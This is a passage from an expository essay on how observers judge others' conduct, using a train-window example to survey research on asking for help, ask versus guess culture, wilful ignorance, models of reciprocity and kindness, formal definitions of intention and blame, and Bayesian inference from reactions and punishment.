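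An observer can therefore fault an actor for not asking even if the passenger turns out to love the air. The total is then 3, which is 0.5 more than if the actor had asked, but at *p* = 0.4 the expected total from opening the window fully without asking was only 0.2. Asking could also have revealed options that aren't in the table, such as swapping seats.

All this assumes a truthful answer. Suppose a fraction *h* of the passengers who mind draughts politely say that they don't. The actor then opens the window on them and the total is −4, so asking is worth

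3(1 − *p*) − 4*ph* − 0.5.

At *p* = 0.4, this equals 1.3 − 1.6*h*. If half of the passengers who mind draughts hide it, asking is worth only 0.5. Opening the window an inch without asking is better whenever more than about 19 per cent of those passengers would hide it.

### Why it can hurt to ask

The passenger could also speak first and ask the actor to close the window. *It Hurts to Ask* (Bénabou, Jaroszewicz and Loewenstein, 2022; summarised on VoxEU) models why people in need often stay silent and why others don't offer to help. The model is a game in three stages. A potential helper first decides whether to offer help. If there is no offer, the person in need decides whether to ask. If they ask, the helper agrees or refuses.

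The helper doesn't know how great the need is, and the person in need doesn't know how much the helper cares about them. The person in need wants to feel valued as well as helped.

Someone who doesn't help when nobody has asked may not have noticed the need. A request rules out that excuse, so at least in the model, someone who refuses after hearing exactly what the other person needs shows that they don't care much.

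Suppose the passenger thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the actor is considerate. A considerate actor would always close the window when asked, and an inconsiderate one would do so half the time, so the probability of agreement is 0.9. By Bayes's rule, agreement raises the probability that the actor is considerate to 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89, and refusal lowers it to 0. These changes cancel on average, so the fear of refusal deters the passenger only if a loss of regard hurts more than an equal gain pleases. The model relies on an asymmetry of this kind, which means a person may avoid asking even when the answer would very probably be yes.

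People with the greatest need may be the least likely to ask for help, because a refusal hurts more when the need is serious. An observer may therefore be wrong to take a passenger's silence as a sign that the draught doesn't bother them much.

A considerate actor may also hesitate to offer. In the model, a helper who offers commits time or effort before knowing whether anybody needs the help, as when someone cooks a meal for a sick friend who may already have eaten. More caring people are more willing to take this risk, so the lack of an offer is slight evidence that the potential helper cares less. This can discourage the person in need from asking, and then both wait. In the model, this is called a "waiting trap", since both would have wanted the help to happen if each had known what the other knew.

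For example, the actor might be ready to close the window but be waiting for the passenger to complain. The passenger might complain if the actor seemed considerate, but take the lack of an offer as evidence that the actor isn't. The observer sees one person shivering and another ignoring it, although neither wants the window open if it makes the passenger cold.

One solution in the model is a "culture of asking", in which everyone expects the person in need to speak first. The lack of an offer is then no sign of unwillingness, so it can't discourage a request. Another is to use an intermediary that makes refusals less visible, such as a crowdfunding site. On a train, the conductor could do the same by asking the whole carriage whether anyone wants the windows closed.

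### Ask culture and guess culture

Some groups already have a custom about who should speak first. The online essay *Ask and Guess* popularised a distinction, taken from an earlier blog post, between ask culture and guess culture. In ask culture, anyone may request anything and anyone may refuse. In guess culture, people should work out whether a request is welcome before making it, and an unwelcome request is rude.

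In the essay's example, a husband asks his wife to iron a shirt while she is packing lunches and not yet dressed. She is angry because she thinks he should have seen that she was busy. He replies that she could just have said no. They agree on what he said and on how busy she was, but he judges the request by ask culture and she by guess culture.

Yudkowsky argues in *Guess/Ask/Tell Culture* that people in a guess culture can't politely refuse a direct request. Someone who wants to keep all their cookies has to hand one over when a guest asks, and may quietly resent it. Adding "it's totally okay if you say no" doesn't help, because the custom still forbids refusal. The guest can't safely ask which custom applies either, because a host who objects to ask culture would feel obliged to agree to it.

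In the window example, *h* is close to 1 in a strict guess culture. Nearly every passenger who minds draughts will say "not at all", so the actor opens the window whatever the passenger wants, and asking only adds awkwardness. At *p* = 0.4, asking is worth −0.3, compared with 0.2 for opening it unasked. An observer from an ask culture would praise the question as considerate, while one from a guess culture would think the actor had pressured the passenger when the turned-up collar already showed that they minded.

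Bénabou, Jaroszewicz and Loewenstein's model helps explain why both customs can last. Asking is safe where people refuse freely, because a refusal may mean only that someone is busy and reveals little about how much they care. If people refuse only in extreme cases, a refusal is a serious insult, so few people will risk asking.

One commenter on *Ask and Guess* argues that ask culture is more efficient because askers rarely misunderstand one another. Another replies with a story about a boss who asks for volunteers to work unpaid overtime, which everyone is free to refuse. At first only the most enthusiastic workers agree, which makes them look good. Others then agree to look enthusiastic too, until the few who still refuse look disloyal and give in. The boss can then learn nothing from a "yes", and has to guess how the workers really feel before asking. This is more or less how *h* could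 rise from 0 to 1 in a workplace where nobody meant to change the customs.

An actor who guesses can also show care for the passenger, as when they notice the collar and close the window unprompted. If the actor asks, the window may still end up in the right position, but the passenger learns less about how closely the actor was paying attention.

Rephrasing a question can sometimes make it easier to answer honestly. One commenter suggests "how many ways should we split this piece of cake?", which assumes that several people want some. The commenter had tried this only about twice, and admitted that the shyer guests might have kept quiet and thought the others were pushy. On the train, "would you like this open or closed?" at least has no obviously polite answer.

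Nearly all the evidence for this distinction is anecdotal. According to the essay, the custom can vary with the situation, so someone might ask freely for a coffee date but propose marriage only when sure of the answer. Commenters point out that guess cultures mostly rely on cues that their members read easily, and look like guesswork mainly to outsiders. An observer from elsewhere may therefore think the actor failed to ask, when a local would think the passenger had already answered.

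### Choosing not to find out

Some people avoid learning what others want even when finding out costs nothing and the answer is certain to be true. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's original experiment, described earlier, 44 per cent of dictators did so. Hua (2025), in *I didn't know either*, used the same two sets of payoffs, each with a probability of one half:

| | If interests conflict | If interests align |
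|---|---|---|
| Option A | Dictator 6, recipient 1 | Dictator 6, recipient 5 |
| Option B | Dictator 5, recipient 5 | Dictator 5, recipient 1 |

A dictator who doesn't look sees only their own payoffs, 6 from option A and 5 from option B. The expected total for both people is 9 under A and 8 under B. A dictator who looks can pick the option with the larger total, which is B when interests conflict and A when they align, and this raises the expected total to 10.5. Looking is therefore worth 1.5 to a dictator who values both people's money equally, and nothing to one who will take the 6 regardless.

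Some of the dictators who declined to look must have been less selfish than that. Only 26 per cent of the group who saw the conflicting payoffs from the start took the larger amount. If the two groups were alike, at least 18 per cent of dictators would have shared equally had they seen the payoffs, but chose not to look. They apparently preferred not to know because knowing would have made them feel obliged to be fair.

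How many people stay ignorant depends heavily on the set-up. Hua draws on earlier studies in which 10, 30 and 70 per cent did so. The 30 and 70 per cent figures come from different versions of the same study. Ignorance was much rarer when dictators had to decide whether to look before they could choose an allocation. If changing the order of the screens can make such a difference, many of those who don't look are probably doing whatever is easiest, with no firm wish to stay ignorant.

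Hua also tested whether other people's behaviour matters. Participants guessed how many earlier players had looked. Hua then told some of them that 10, 30 or 70 per cent had stayed ignorant, and told others nothing. People were more likely to look when they learned that most others had. Those who had expected widespread ignorance changed their behaviour only when they learned that only 10 per cent had stayed ignorant. Hua found no sign that participants exaggerated other people's ignorance to excuse their own. An actor who doesn't ask about the window may simply believe that hardly anybody does.

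Observers treat this kind of ignorance as a partial excuse, as Krupka and Weber's ratings showed. *Norms as obligations* (Hoeft, Kurschilgen and Mill, 2025) describes an experiment by Bartling and colleagues in which people could punish one another. Ignorance protected people from punishment for a selfish result, but their peers punished them for staying ignorant. Similarly, an observer can excuse the draught, which the actor who opened the window did not foresee, and still blame the actor for not asking.

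Hoeft and colleagues' own experiment suggests a more innocent reason for not looking. They used a similar game with hidden payoffs, in which the experimenter sometimes requested a particular choice. Some requests favoured the dictator and others called for a sacrifice. Participants largely complied with both kinds. With either kind, they were less interested in finding out how their choice would affect the recipient, even though looking was free. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that legal rules similarly give people a reason to stop weighing considerations that the rules have already settled.

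An experimenter's request is a weak substitute for a law or a custom, but people may treat customs about train windows in the same way. An actor who believes that whoever sits by the window decides whether it is open may never wonder what the passenger opposite wants. Someone watching from the corner seat can't distinguish that actor from one who suspected the passenger would mind and preferred not to hear it.

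## Judging the intention behind an action

One actor may open the train window because they think the person sitting beside it gets to decide, and another because they hope the passenger opposite will leave. Most people would judge the two differently, but an observer in the corner seat cannot see either motive. Economists who study reciprocity, the tendency to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness, face the same difficulty. They measure kindness by comparing what the actor gave the other person with what the actor could have given.

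### Kindness as a comparison

The economist Matthew Rabin introduced this measure in 1993. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, extended it to games in which people take turns and can revise their opinions of one another along the way. Their formula is

kindness = what the actor expects the other person to get − reference payoff,

where

reference payoff = ½ × (the most the actor could have given + the least the actor could have given efficiently).

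All the amounts are material payoffs. The midpoint was Rabin's idea, and Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger admit they have no deep reason for choosing it over another point in between. It is simple, and they say the choice doesn't affect the general pattern of their results.

*Modelling Kindness* (Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, 2018) gives an example in which the same act with the same result is kind or unkind under the formula, depending on the alternative. Someone chooses an option that gives 1 to each of two people. If the only other option would have given 3 to the chooser and 0 to the other person, the reference payoff is ½ × (1 + 0) = 0.5, so the choice has a kindness of 0.5. If the other option would have given 0 to the chooser and 3 to the other person, the reference payoff is ½ × (1 + 3) = 2, so the kindness is −1.

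The word "efficiently" excludes pointlessly destructive options. Suppose the chooser in the second case also had an option that gave both people −100. If that option counted, the reference payoff would fall to ½ × (3 − 100) = −48.5, and the choice would have a kindness of 49.5 only because the chooser had not taken the destructive option. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger therefore leave out an option if some alternative is never worse for anyone, whatever the other people do, and is sometimes better for someone.

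A person who cares about reciprocity then maximises

own material payoff + *Y* × (own kindness to the other person) × (the other person's perceived kindness).

*Y* measures how much reciprocity matters to this person. The product is positive when both kindnesses have the same sign, so the person gains from helping someone who has been kind and from hurting someone who has been unkind.

The formula uses the payoff that the actor expects the other person to get. If the actor believes that the passenger opposite minds draughts, opening the window gives the passenger −6 and keeping it closed gives 0. The reference payoff is −3, so opening has a kindness of −3. If the actor believes that the passenger likes fresh air, keeping the window closed is inefficient because it is worse for both. The reference payoff is then 1, the same as the passenger gets from the open window, so opening has a kindness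 of 0. An actor who opens the window because they wrongly believe that the passenger likes fresh air has therefore not been unkind, even if the draught bothers the passenger. To apply the formula, an observer needs some idea of what the actor believed but does not need to know the actor's motive.

It may seem odd that an act which benefits both people counts as neither kind nor unkind. This matters more in a game about wages, where a firm can pay a high wage that costs it 1 and is worth 2 to the worker. The worker can then make an effort that costs the worker 1 and is worth 2 to the firm. Suppose the firm expects effort only in return for a high wage. Each side then expects 1 from the high wage and 0 from the low one. In Rabin's version of the formula, the low wage is inefficient given what the firm expects, so the high wage isn't kind and the worker has no reason to make an effort in return.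 Yet workers in experiments do respond to high wages with effort. Under Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's definition, the low wage remains efficient because it would earn the firm more if the worker made an effort regardless. The high wage then has a kindness of 0.5. They argue that friends who treat us well are still kind if they expect to benefit from the friendship.

Isoni and Sugden found a flaw in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's own definition. Suppose you can keep things as they are, with 0 for each person, or trust somebody who can then cooperate, giving 1 to each, or refuse. If refusing gives you ½ and leaves the other person with −½, trusting someone you expect to cooperate has a kindness of ½. If refusing gives ½ to both, the kindness is 0, because keeping things as they are has become inefficient. The two games differ only in a payoff that you don't expect to occur. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's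 revised definition leaves out any option that is never better for the actor than some alternative and sometimes worse, regardless of its effect on the other person. In both games this rules out keeping things as they are, so trusting has a kindness of 0.

Neither definition deals with a harmful option that benefits the actor. Suppose the passenger dislikes draughts, and the actor can open the window fully, open it an inch or keep it closed, giving the passenger payoffs of −6, −2 and 0. The reference payoff is −3, so opening the window an inch has a kindness of 1. If the actor could only open it an inch or keep it closed, the reference payoff would be −1 and the same act would have a kindness of −1. As in Kimbrough and Vostroknutov's theory, an act looks better when the actor could have done something worse.

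### The same offer with different alternatives

People judge an offer partly by its alternatives. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) tested this with small versions of the ultimatum game described earlier. In every version, the proposer could offer to keep 8 points and give the responder 2, but the other available offer varied. The last column gives the kindness of the 8–2 offer by Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula, assuming the proposer expected the responder to accept.

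| Other available offer (proposer–responder) | Responders who rejected 8–2 | Kindness of 8–2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 44% | −1.5 |
| 2–8 | 27% | −3 |
| 8–2 (no real choice) | 18% | 0 |
| 10–0 | 9% | 1 |

Responders rejected 8–2 about five times as often when the proposer could have divided the points equally as when the only alternative was to offer nothing. If they had cared only about the final amounts, they would have rejected it equally often in all four games.

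The formula correctly predicts that rejections will be less common in the last two games than in the first two. But it rates 8–2 as twice as unkind when the alternative was 2–8 as when it was 5–5, whereas responders rejected 8–2 less often in the first case. They apparently didn't blame a proposer much for not taking the smaller share. The formula also fails to explain why 18 per cent rejected the offer when the proposer had no choice. Some people seem to dislike such an unequal result even when nobody intended it.

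Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, therefore base kindness on both outcome and intention. They multiply the difference between the two people's payoffs, here 2 − 8 = −6, by a factor for how intentional that difference was. The factor is 1 if the proposer could have offered 5–5. It is lower in the other three games, where it reflects how much the responder dislikes inequality that nobody chose. This correctly predicts that rejections will be most common when 5–5 was available, but it treats the other three games alike, so it does not explain the fall from 27 to 9 per cent.

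Dhaene and Bouckaert (2007), in *Sequential Reciprocity in Two-Player, Two-Stage Games*, tested Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's theory more directly by asking players what they believed. About 80 per cent of first movers did what was best for their own earnings, what the theory predicts for someone who cares about reciprocity, or both. Nearly all the others were kinder than the theory predicts. This is only modest support for the theory, since some of the 80 per cent may simply have been selfish.

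To judge the actor in the compartment by this kind of comparison, an observer has to know what the actor could have done. That depends on whether the window can open just an inch or only fully, which the observer may not be able to tell from across the compartment.

### What one act reveals about altruism or spite

Instead of measuring the kindness of an act, an observer can treat the act as evidence of how much the actor cares about the other person. David K. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, proposed a model in which a person's utility is

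own income + *w* × other person's income.

A positive *w* is altruism and a negative one is spite. People don't know one another's underlying altruism, so they have to infer it from moves in the game, and what they infer affects how they respond. The weight is

*w* = (*a* + λ*b*) / (1 + λ),

where *a* is the person's own altruism, between −1 and 1, *b* is the altruism they think the other person has, and λ is how much that matters to them. Suppose *a* is 0.2 and λ is 0.5. Towards someone whose altruism they put at 0.5, this person has a *w* of 0.3. Towards someone they put at −0.5, *w* is about −0.03, so a mildly generous person becomes very slightly spiteful.

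David Levine estimated how altruism and spite vary in the population from ultimatum games and the last round of the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let the money grow. The same estimates explained behaviour in the centipede's earlier rounds reasonably well, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data that produced them. In *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, Rotemberg proposes instead that people become angry only with those whose altruism falls below some minimum. This also accounts for the many equal offers, with parameter values that Rotemberg considers more plausible.

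Under the model, one act in the compartment may reveal little about the actor's intention. Suppose the actor knows that the passenger opposite minds draughts. Opening the window is then worth 2 − 6*w* to the actor, which is positive when *w* is below 1/3. An observer who sees the actor open the window learns that the actor doesn't care very much about the passenger, but can't tell whether the actor is slightly considerate, indifferent or spiteful.

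Suppose that of every ten actors, two are spiteful (*w* = −0.5), five are indifferent (*w* = 0) and three have a *w* of 0.5. Seeing the window open rules out the last three. The probability that the actor is spiteful rises from 0.2 to 2/7, or about 0.29, so indifference is still the more likely explanation.

Now suppose the actor is as unsure as the observer and puts the probability that the passenger minds at 0.4. Opening the window is then worth 2 − 1.8*w*, which is positive for every *w* up to 1. Even an actor who values the passenger's comfort as much as their own would open it, so the observer can't tell from the act how much the actor cares. An observer who wrongly assumes the actor knew the passenger minded will infer indifference or spite from an act that a considerate person would also have chosen.

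Acts that leave the actor worse off are more informative. If the actor also dislikes cold air and loses 1 from the draught, opening the window on a passenger known to mind is worthwhile only if *w* is below −1/6, which means the actor is spiteful. An actor who gives up 2 by keeping the window closed for that passenger has a *w* above 1/3, unless they only feared a complaint.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer who offers 5–5 may be generous or may only be avoiding a rejection. A proposer who gives the responder's payoff a weight of *w*, and expects the responder to accept either offer, values 8–2 at 8 + 2*w* and 5–5 at 5 + 5*w*, and so prefers 8–2 whenever *w* is below 1. But a proposer with *w* below 1 may still offer 5–5 if they fear that the responder would reject 8–2.

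### Which effects the actor intended

An actor who cares little about the passenger hasn't necessarily opened the window to make the passenger cold. In 2015, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues proposed a way to distinguish indifference from intent. Kleiman-Weiner's *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"* describes it as comparing what someone did with what they would have done in other circumstances. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) develops a similar test using equations that describe what causes what. Roughly, someone intends an effect if they would have acted differently had the act made no difference to that effect.

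The main example is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. If pulling the lever made no difference to whether the one person died, the actor would still pull it to save the five, so the actor did not intend the death. If pulling it made no difference to whether the five died, the actor would have no reason to pull it, so the actor did intend to save them.

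In another version, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley will stop only if it hits the person on the side track. The actor now needs the collision and so intends it. The actor also intends the death if the observer models being hit and dying as a single event, but not if the observer models them as separate events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the observer's model in this way, and suggest treating the two events as one if the actor couldn't imagine the person surviving.

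In the compartment, the observer can imagine a glass screen that keeps the air away from the passenger opposite. An actor who wanted fresh air would still open the window, but one who wanted to drive the passenger out, or to cool a passenger who looked flushed, would not. The test therefore separates an intended effect from a side effect, but the observer still has to work out whether the actor intended discomfort or relief. Because the screen is imaginary, the observer can only guess what the actor would have done from what the actor seems to want.

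The simple test fails when either of two effects would have been reason enough to act. Louis plants a bomb to kill Rufus and Sibella. He would still have planted it if it could affect only one of them, whichever one that was, so by the simple test he intended neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of effects that together explain the act. Louis would not have planted the bomb if it could affect neither of them, so he intended both deaths.

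The intention behind an action also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Suppose someone can save George, save both Tom and Jim but ruin a pair of new shoes, or do nothing, and they save George. They intended only to save George if the alternative is doing nothing, but they also intended to save the shoes if the alternative is saving Tom and Jim. The observer has to decide which comparison to make, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including whatever society regards as the moral choice.

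Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues combine the inferred intention with the consequences to judge whether an act is permissible. Their model generalises the doctrine of double effect, an old moral rule that permits an act with a bad side effect if the actor intends only the good effects and these outweigh the bad. The observer is unsure what the actor intended, so the model gives degrees of permissibility, much as people do. In their experiments, more people approved of pulling the lever when it saved more lives. When there was one person on each track, more people approved if pulling the lever saved the actor's brother.

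The brother's presence may matter partly because it provides an innocent motive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 actors want the person on the side track dead, and 9 of those 10 would pull the lever. If pulling it only exchanges one stranger for another, perhaps 9 of the other 90 actors would bother, so half of those who pull it want the person dead. If pulling it saves the actor's brother, 81 of the other 90 would do it, so only a tenth of those who pull it want the person dead. An act that looks hostile could therefore be understandable if it involves a relationship the observer doesn't know about.

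### How much the actor is to blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame separately from intention, and always as blame for a particular outcome. To find it, compare the act with an alternative:

blameworthiness = increase in the probability of the outcome × (*N* − extra cost of the alternative) / *N*.

The increase counts as 0 if the act made the outcome less likely, and the extra cost counts as 0 if the alternative was no more costly. *N* is larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less weight cost has as an excuse. The actor's degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all the alternatives.

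In one of their cases, six people will die if an actor does nothing. If the actor pulls a lever, five will still die, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. If pulling the lever requires no sacrifice, an actor who does nothing has a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth death and 0 for the other five. In another case, Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's sacrifice would have decided whether Tom lived, but it is so great that his blameworthiness for Tom's death can be close to 0.

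To apply the same calculation to the window, let the outcome be that the passenger suffers from a draught, let the probability that they mind draughts be 0.4, and let *N* be 10. Keeping the window closed would have cost the actor 2 in fresh air, so opening it has a blameworthiness of 0.4 × 8/10 = 0.32 relative to keeping it closed. Asking first would have cost 0.5 in awkwardness, plus a 0.4 chance of losing the fresh air, for an expected cost of 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.3. Relative to asking, opening the window has a blameworthiness of 0.4 × 8.7/10, or about 0.35. This figure is higher, so the strongest complaint is that the actor didn't ask. The result depends heavily on *N*, since the same figure falls to about 0.23 if *N* is 3, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the weight to give cost is somewhat subjective.

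Counting cost also helps with the ultimatum game. Suppose the outcome is that the responder is offered no more than 2, and the cost is the number of points the proposer would have given up by choosing the alternative. With *N* at 10, offering 8–2 has a blameworthiness of 0.7 if the alternative was 5–5, 0.4 if it was 2–8, and 0 in the other two games. This matches the order of the two higher rejection rates, which Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's formula reversed. It is only a rough check, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner didn't design the definition for this experiment.

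Blameworthiness can be calculated from a probability other than the actor's own. A doctor may honestly believe that a drug is safe only because they were too lazy to read the warnings, and a drunk driver may honestly expect to get home without an accident. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probability the doctor would have assigned after reading the warnings. If the passenger opposite had visibly chosen a warm seat, a reasonable actor might have put the probability at 0.83, and the blameworthiness of opening the window would be about 0.66 even if the actor never looked. Under this definition, avoiding the evidence doesn't reduce an actor's blame, whereas Krupka and Weber's raters were much more lenient towards dictators who chose not to look.

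The definition gives some surprising results. A murderer has a blameworthiness of 0 for an intended death if somebody else was certain to kill the victim anyway. If a fishery is bound to collapse because everyone else is overfishing, each fisher also has a blameworthiness of 0 for the collapse, although all of them together could have prevented it. Someone who diverts the trolley has a blameworthiness of 1 for the one death, if cost is no excuse, although most people approve of the action. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that "responsible" might be a better word than "blameworthy". They also keep intention and blame as separate measures, since it isn't clear how to combine them.

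### Blaming the person and judging the act

Psychologists have found that people make several of these judgements separately. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on when an actor's intentions and beliefs affect moral judgement. In experiments by Fiery Cushman, people judged how wrong an act was mainly by whether the actor wanted and expected to cause harm. When they decided how much to blame or punish the actor, they also gave considerable weight to whether the harm occurred. People can therefore see a failed attempt to hurt someone as being as wrong as a successful one, and may still punish somebody for an accident.

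Suppose the actor opened the window as a favour to a flushed passenger who hates draughts. The actor meant to help, so Cushman's results suggest that few people would think the act very wrong. The actor may still deserve some blame, depending on how good the evidence was that the passenger wanted air. A red face alone might excuse the mistake, but if the passenger was also wearing a buttoned coat and scarf, the actor probably should have asked. If people on this line always ask first, the act was still inappropriate, even though the observer might think well of the actor.

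Appropriateness can depend partly on the actor's state of mind, though. A shared standard can take into account what an actor knew, as it did for the dictators who hadn't looked. But a rater can apply that part of the standard only if the description includes this information, and an observer on a train has no such description.

Observers often infer an actor's state of mind from the result. Kneer and Machery found that people inferred more carelessness from the same conduct when the harm was severe, and that this inference only partly explained why they punished severe harm more. In Joshua Knobe's studies, people said that an actor had caused a harmful side effect intentionally, but not a helpful one. The counterfactual test gives the same answer for both, since the actor would have acted the same way without either effect. So the test doesn't fully capture what people mean by "intentionally".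 If people judge opening a window in the same way, they will more readily say that the actor chilled the passenger on purpose than that the actor refreshed them on purpose.

Knowing something about the actor's character can also mislead an observer. In a study by Mark Alicke, a speeding driver caused an accident. People thought the driver was more reckless or selfish if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present, though the driving and the accident were the same. Judgements of the person can differ from judgements of the act. Kupfer and colleagues cite research in which people thought a chief executive who asked for a marble table engraved with their own likeness had a worse character than one who asked for a cash bonus, although they considered neither request wrong.

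Courts often judge an action without asking what the person was thinking. In a negligence case, an English court asks what a reasonable person would have done, so it can judge a learner driver by the standard of a qualified one. Strict liability goes further and holds people responsible for certain harms even if they took care. Many places once excused a dog's owner the first time the dog bit someone, because the owner could not have known it was dangerous, but have since made owners liable for the first bite. Some customs on a train may work in a similar way. If the custom is to ask before opening a window, an observer can judge whether a passenger behaved appropriately without guessing at their motives.

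Kupfer and colleagues explain these differences by suggesting that people consider an actor's state of mind when this is worth the effort, for example when they need to decide whom to trust. They suggest that people rely on outcomes when intentions are hard to establish and deterring harm matters more. This account fits the evidence they review, but it could also fit many other patterns. It would be easier to test if they specified in advance how much weight people will give to intentions in a particular situation.

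The weight people give to intention also varies between societies. A study of ten communities cited by Kupfer and colleagues found that people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to an actor's state of mind than people in eight small-scale societies, though judgements in every community also varied with the situation. Two passengers from different places could agree that the actor meant well and still disagree about how much that excuses the draught.

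## Emotion and temperament in the people observed

When the actor opens a train window, the passenger opposite scowls. The passenger may mind the draught, or may be an irritable person who scowls at most things. Temperament, a person's stable tendency to react emotionally with a certain speed and strength, is a confound here because it changes how the passenger reacts without changing how unwelcome the draught is.

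### What a scowl is worth

The observer still thinks there is a 0.4 probability that the passenger minds draughts. Suppose the observer also thinks that three passengers in ten are irritable, and that irritable people are no more likely than calm ones to mind draughts. With some invented probabilities of a scowl, 1,000 passengers would react like this:

| Kind of passenger | Number | Probability of a scowl | Number who scowl |
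|---|---|---|---|
| Minds draughts, calm | 280 | 0.6 | 168 |
| Minds draughts, irritable | 120 | 0.9 | 108 |
| Doesn't mind, calm | 420 | 0.05 | 21 |
| Doesn't mind, irritable | 180 | 0.6 | 108 |

In all, 405 passengers scowl, and 276 of them mind draughts. The scowl therefore raises the probability that this passenger minds draughts from 0.4 to 0.68. It also raises the probability that the passenger is irritable from 0.3 to 0.53. Estimating two unknowns together from one piece of evidence is called joint inference.

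If the observer knows that the scowling passenger is calm, only the 189 calm scowlers matter. Of these, 168 mind draughts, so the probability that the passenger does is 0.89. If the observer knows that the passenger is irritable, the probability is only 0.5. The difference arises because calm passengers who mind draughts are twelve times as likely to scowl as calm passengers who don't, while for irritable passengers the ratio is only one and a half.

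The passenger's temper is evidence about whether they mind draughts only once the observer has seen the scowl. If the passenger later snaps at the ticket inspector for no reason, the observer should become less confident that the scowl was about the window.

Temperament also affects what the observer can learn from a passenger who doesn't scowl. The probability that they mind draughts falls to 0.22 if they are calm and to 0.14 if they are irritable, since an irritable person who minded would almost certainly have shown it.

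The scowl came after the actor opened the window, so it can't show that opening it was unreasonable, but it does affect what the actor should do next. With the totals used earlier, leaving the window open an inch is best if the probability that the passenger minds is 0.68 or 0.5, and closing it is best if the probability is 0.89. An observer who treats every scowl as if it came from a calm person would therefore blame the actor for leaving the window open an inch, when that may be the best choice.

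The passenger might also like fresh air but resent not being asked. In that case the scowl is evidence about the custom on this line, not about whether the passenger minds draughts.

### Learning about an act and its punisher together

People face a similar problem when they see an authority punish someone. A harsh punishment may mean that the act was very wrong, or that the authority is unfair. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, propose that observers work out both at once. In their model, observers imagine an authority who chooses a response by adding up three considerations:

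total utility = bias × effect on the target + justice motive × proportionality + selfishness × effect on the authority.

Two constants, left out here, scale the last two terms. The effect on the target is zero if the authority does nothing, and becomes more negative as the punishment gets harsher. Bias ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. An authority with a negative bias gains utility from hurting the target, and one with a positive bias wants to protect them. The justice motive and selfishness each range from 0 to 1.

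Proportionality depends on harshness, which rises with the harm to the target and falls with the wrongness of the act. Proportionality is greatest when harshness is zero, meaning the punishment fits the act, and declines if the punishment is too lenient or too harsh. A constant, γ, sets how much worse it is to be too harsh than too lenient.

The imagined authority chooses by a softmax rule, and the observer uses Bayes's rule to reason backwards:

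P(wrongness, motives | response) ∝ P(response | wrongness, motives) × P(wrongness, motives).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the observer's prior, so two observers with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same punishment.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a conductor orders the actor out of the compartment for opening the window. A just conductor would do this with probability 0.8 if the act was seriously wrong and 0.1 if it wasn't. An indiscriminate conductor would do it half the time in either case. Three passengers in the corridor see the actor leave.

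| Observer's starting view | Probability that the act was wrong, before and after | Probability that the conductor is just, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the conductor, unsure about the act | 0.5 → 0.85 | 0.9 → 0.89 |
| Thinks the act was wrong, unsure about the conductor | 0.9 → 0.95 | 0.5 → 0.59 |
| Thinks the act was harmless, unsure about the conductor | 0.1 → 0.19 | 0.5 → 0.25 |

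The first observer mostly learns about windows, and the third mostly learns about the conductor.

### Testing the model

Radkani and Saxe (2023) first tested a simpler model, which left out what the authority itself stood to gain or lose, in a conference paper also called *What people learn from punishment*. They had 100 American adults read five stories about imaginary societies, so that nobody would already have a view of the acts. When the story described the authority as legitimate, participants judged punished acts to be about 1.7 points more wrong, on a seven-point scale, than unpunished ones. When the authority was illegitimate, the difference was about half as large, and participants were more likely to say they didn't know how wrong the act was.

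The 2025 paper reports four preregistered experiments, the first three with 1,254 people in total. In a typical story from those three, an authority named Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated the authority's motives and how wrong the act was, both before they learned what the authority did and after each possible response.

The first experiment, with 358 people, varied what participants knew about the act or about the authority's concern for justice. Participants who already thought the act was wrong rated an authority who punished it about 2.2 points more just than one who did nothing, while those who thought it was harmless rated the punisher about 1.5 points less just. They also tended to see an authority who punished a harmless act as biased against the target, and one who ignored a wrong act as biased in the target's favour.

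In the second experiment, with 535 people, the authority was sometimes the target's ally and sometimes a competitor. Participants learned more about the act from an unexpected response, such as punishment by an ally, though the result fell just short of statistical significance in one of the two conditions that tested this. The third experiment, with 361 people, varied whether punishing helped or hurt the authority. Participants saw authorities who acted against their own interests as less selfish.

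Radkani and colleagues fitted the model to the first experiment and used it unchanged to predict the second and third. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in belief was 0.87 for wrongness, 0.77 for the justice motive, 0.90 for bias and 0.65 for selfishness. Simpler models that included only the punishment's effects on the target and the authority did worse on all four. This is good evidence that people's judgements of the act and the punisher depend on each other. Participants also thought that unjust authorities were more selfish, and that authorities who acted against their own interests cared more about justice, but the model did not predict either pattern.

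The experiments tested beliefs about an authority's motives and never varied anyone's temper, so applying the model to the scowling passenger goes beyond what they tested. An irritable passenger scowls without much regard to what happened, somewhat as an authority with a weak justice motive punishes without much regard to how wrong an act was. A scowl from a calm passenger is also unexpected, like punishment by an ally. But the imagined authority weighs consequences before responding, whereas a passenger may scowl before thinking.

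### Why the same punishment can divide people

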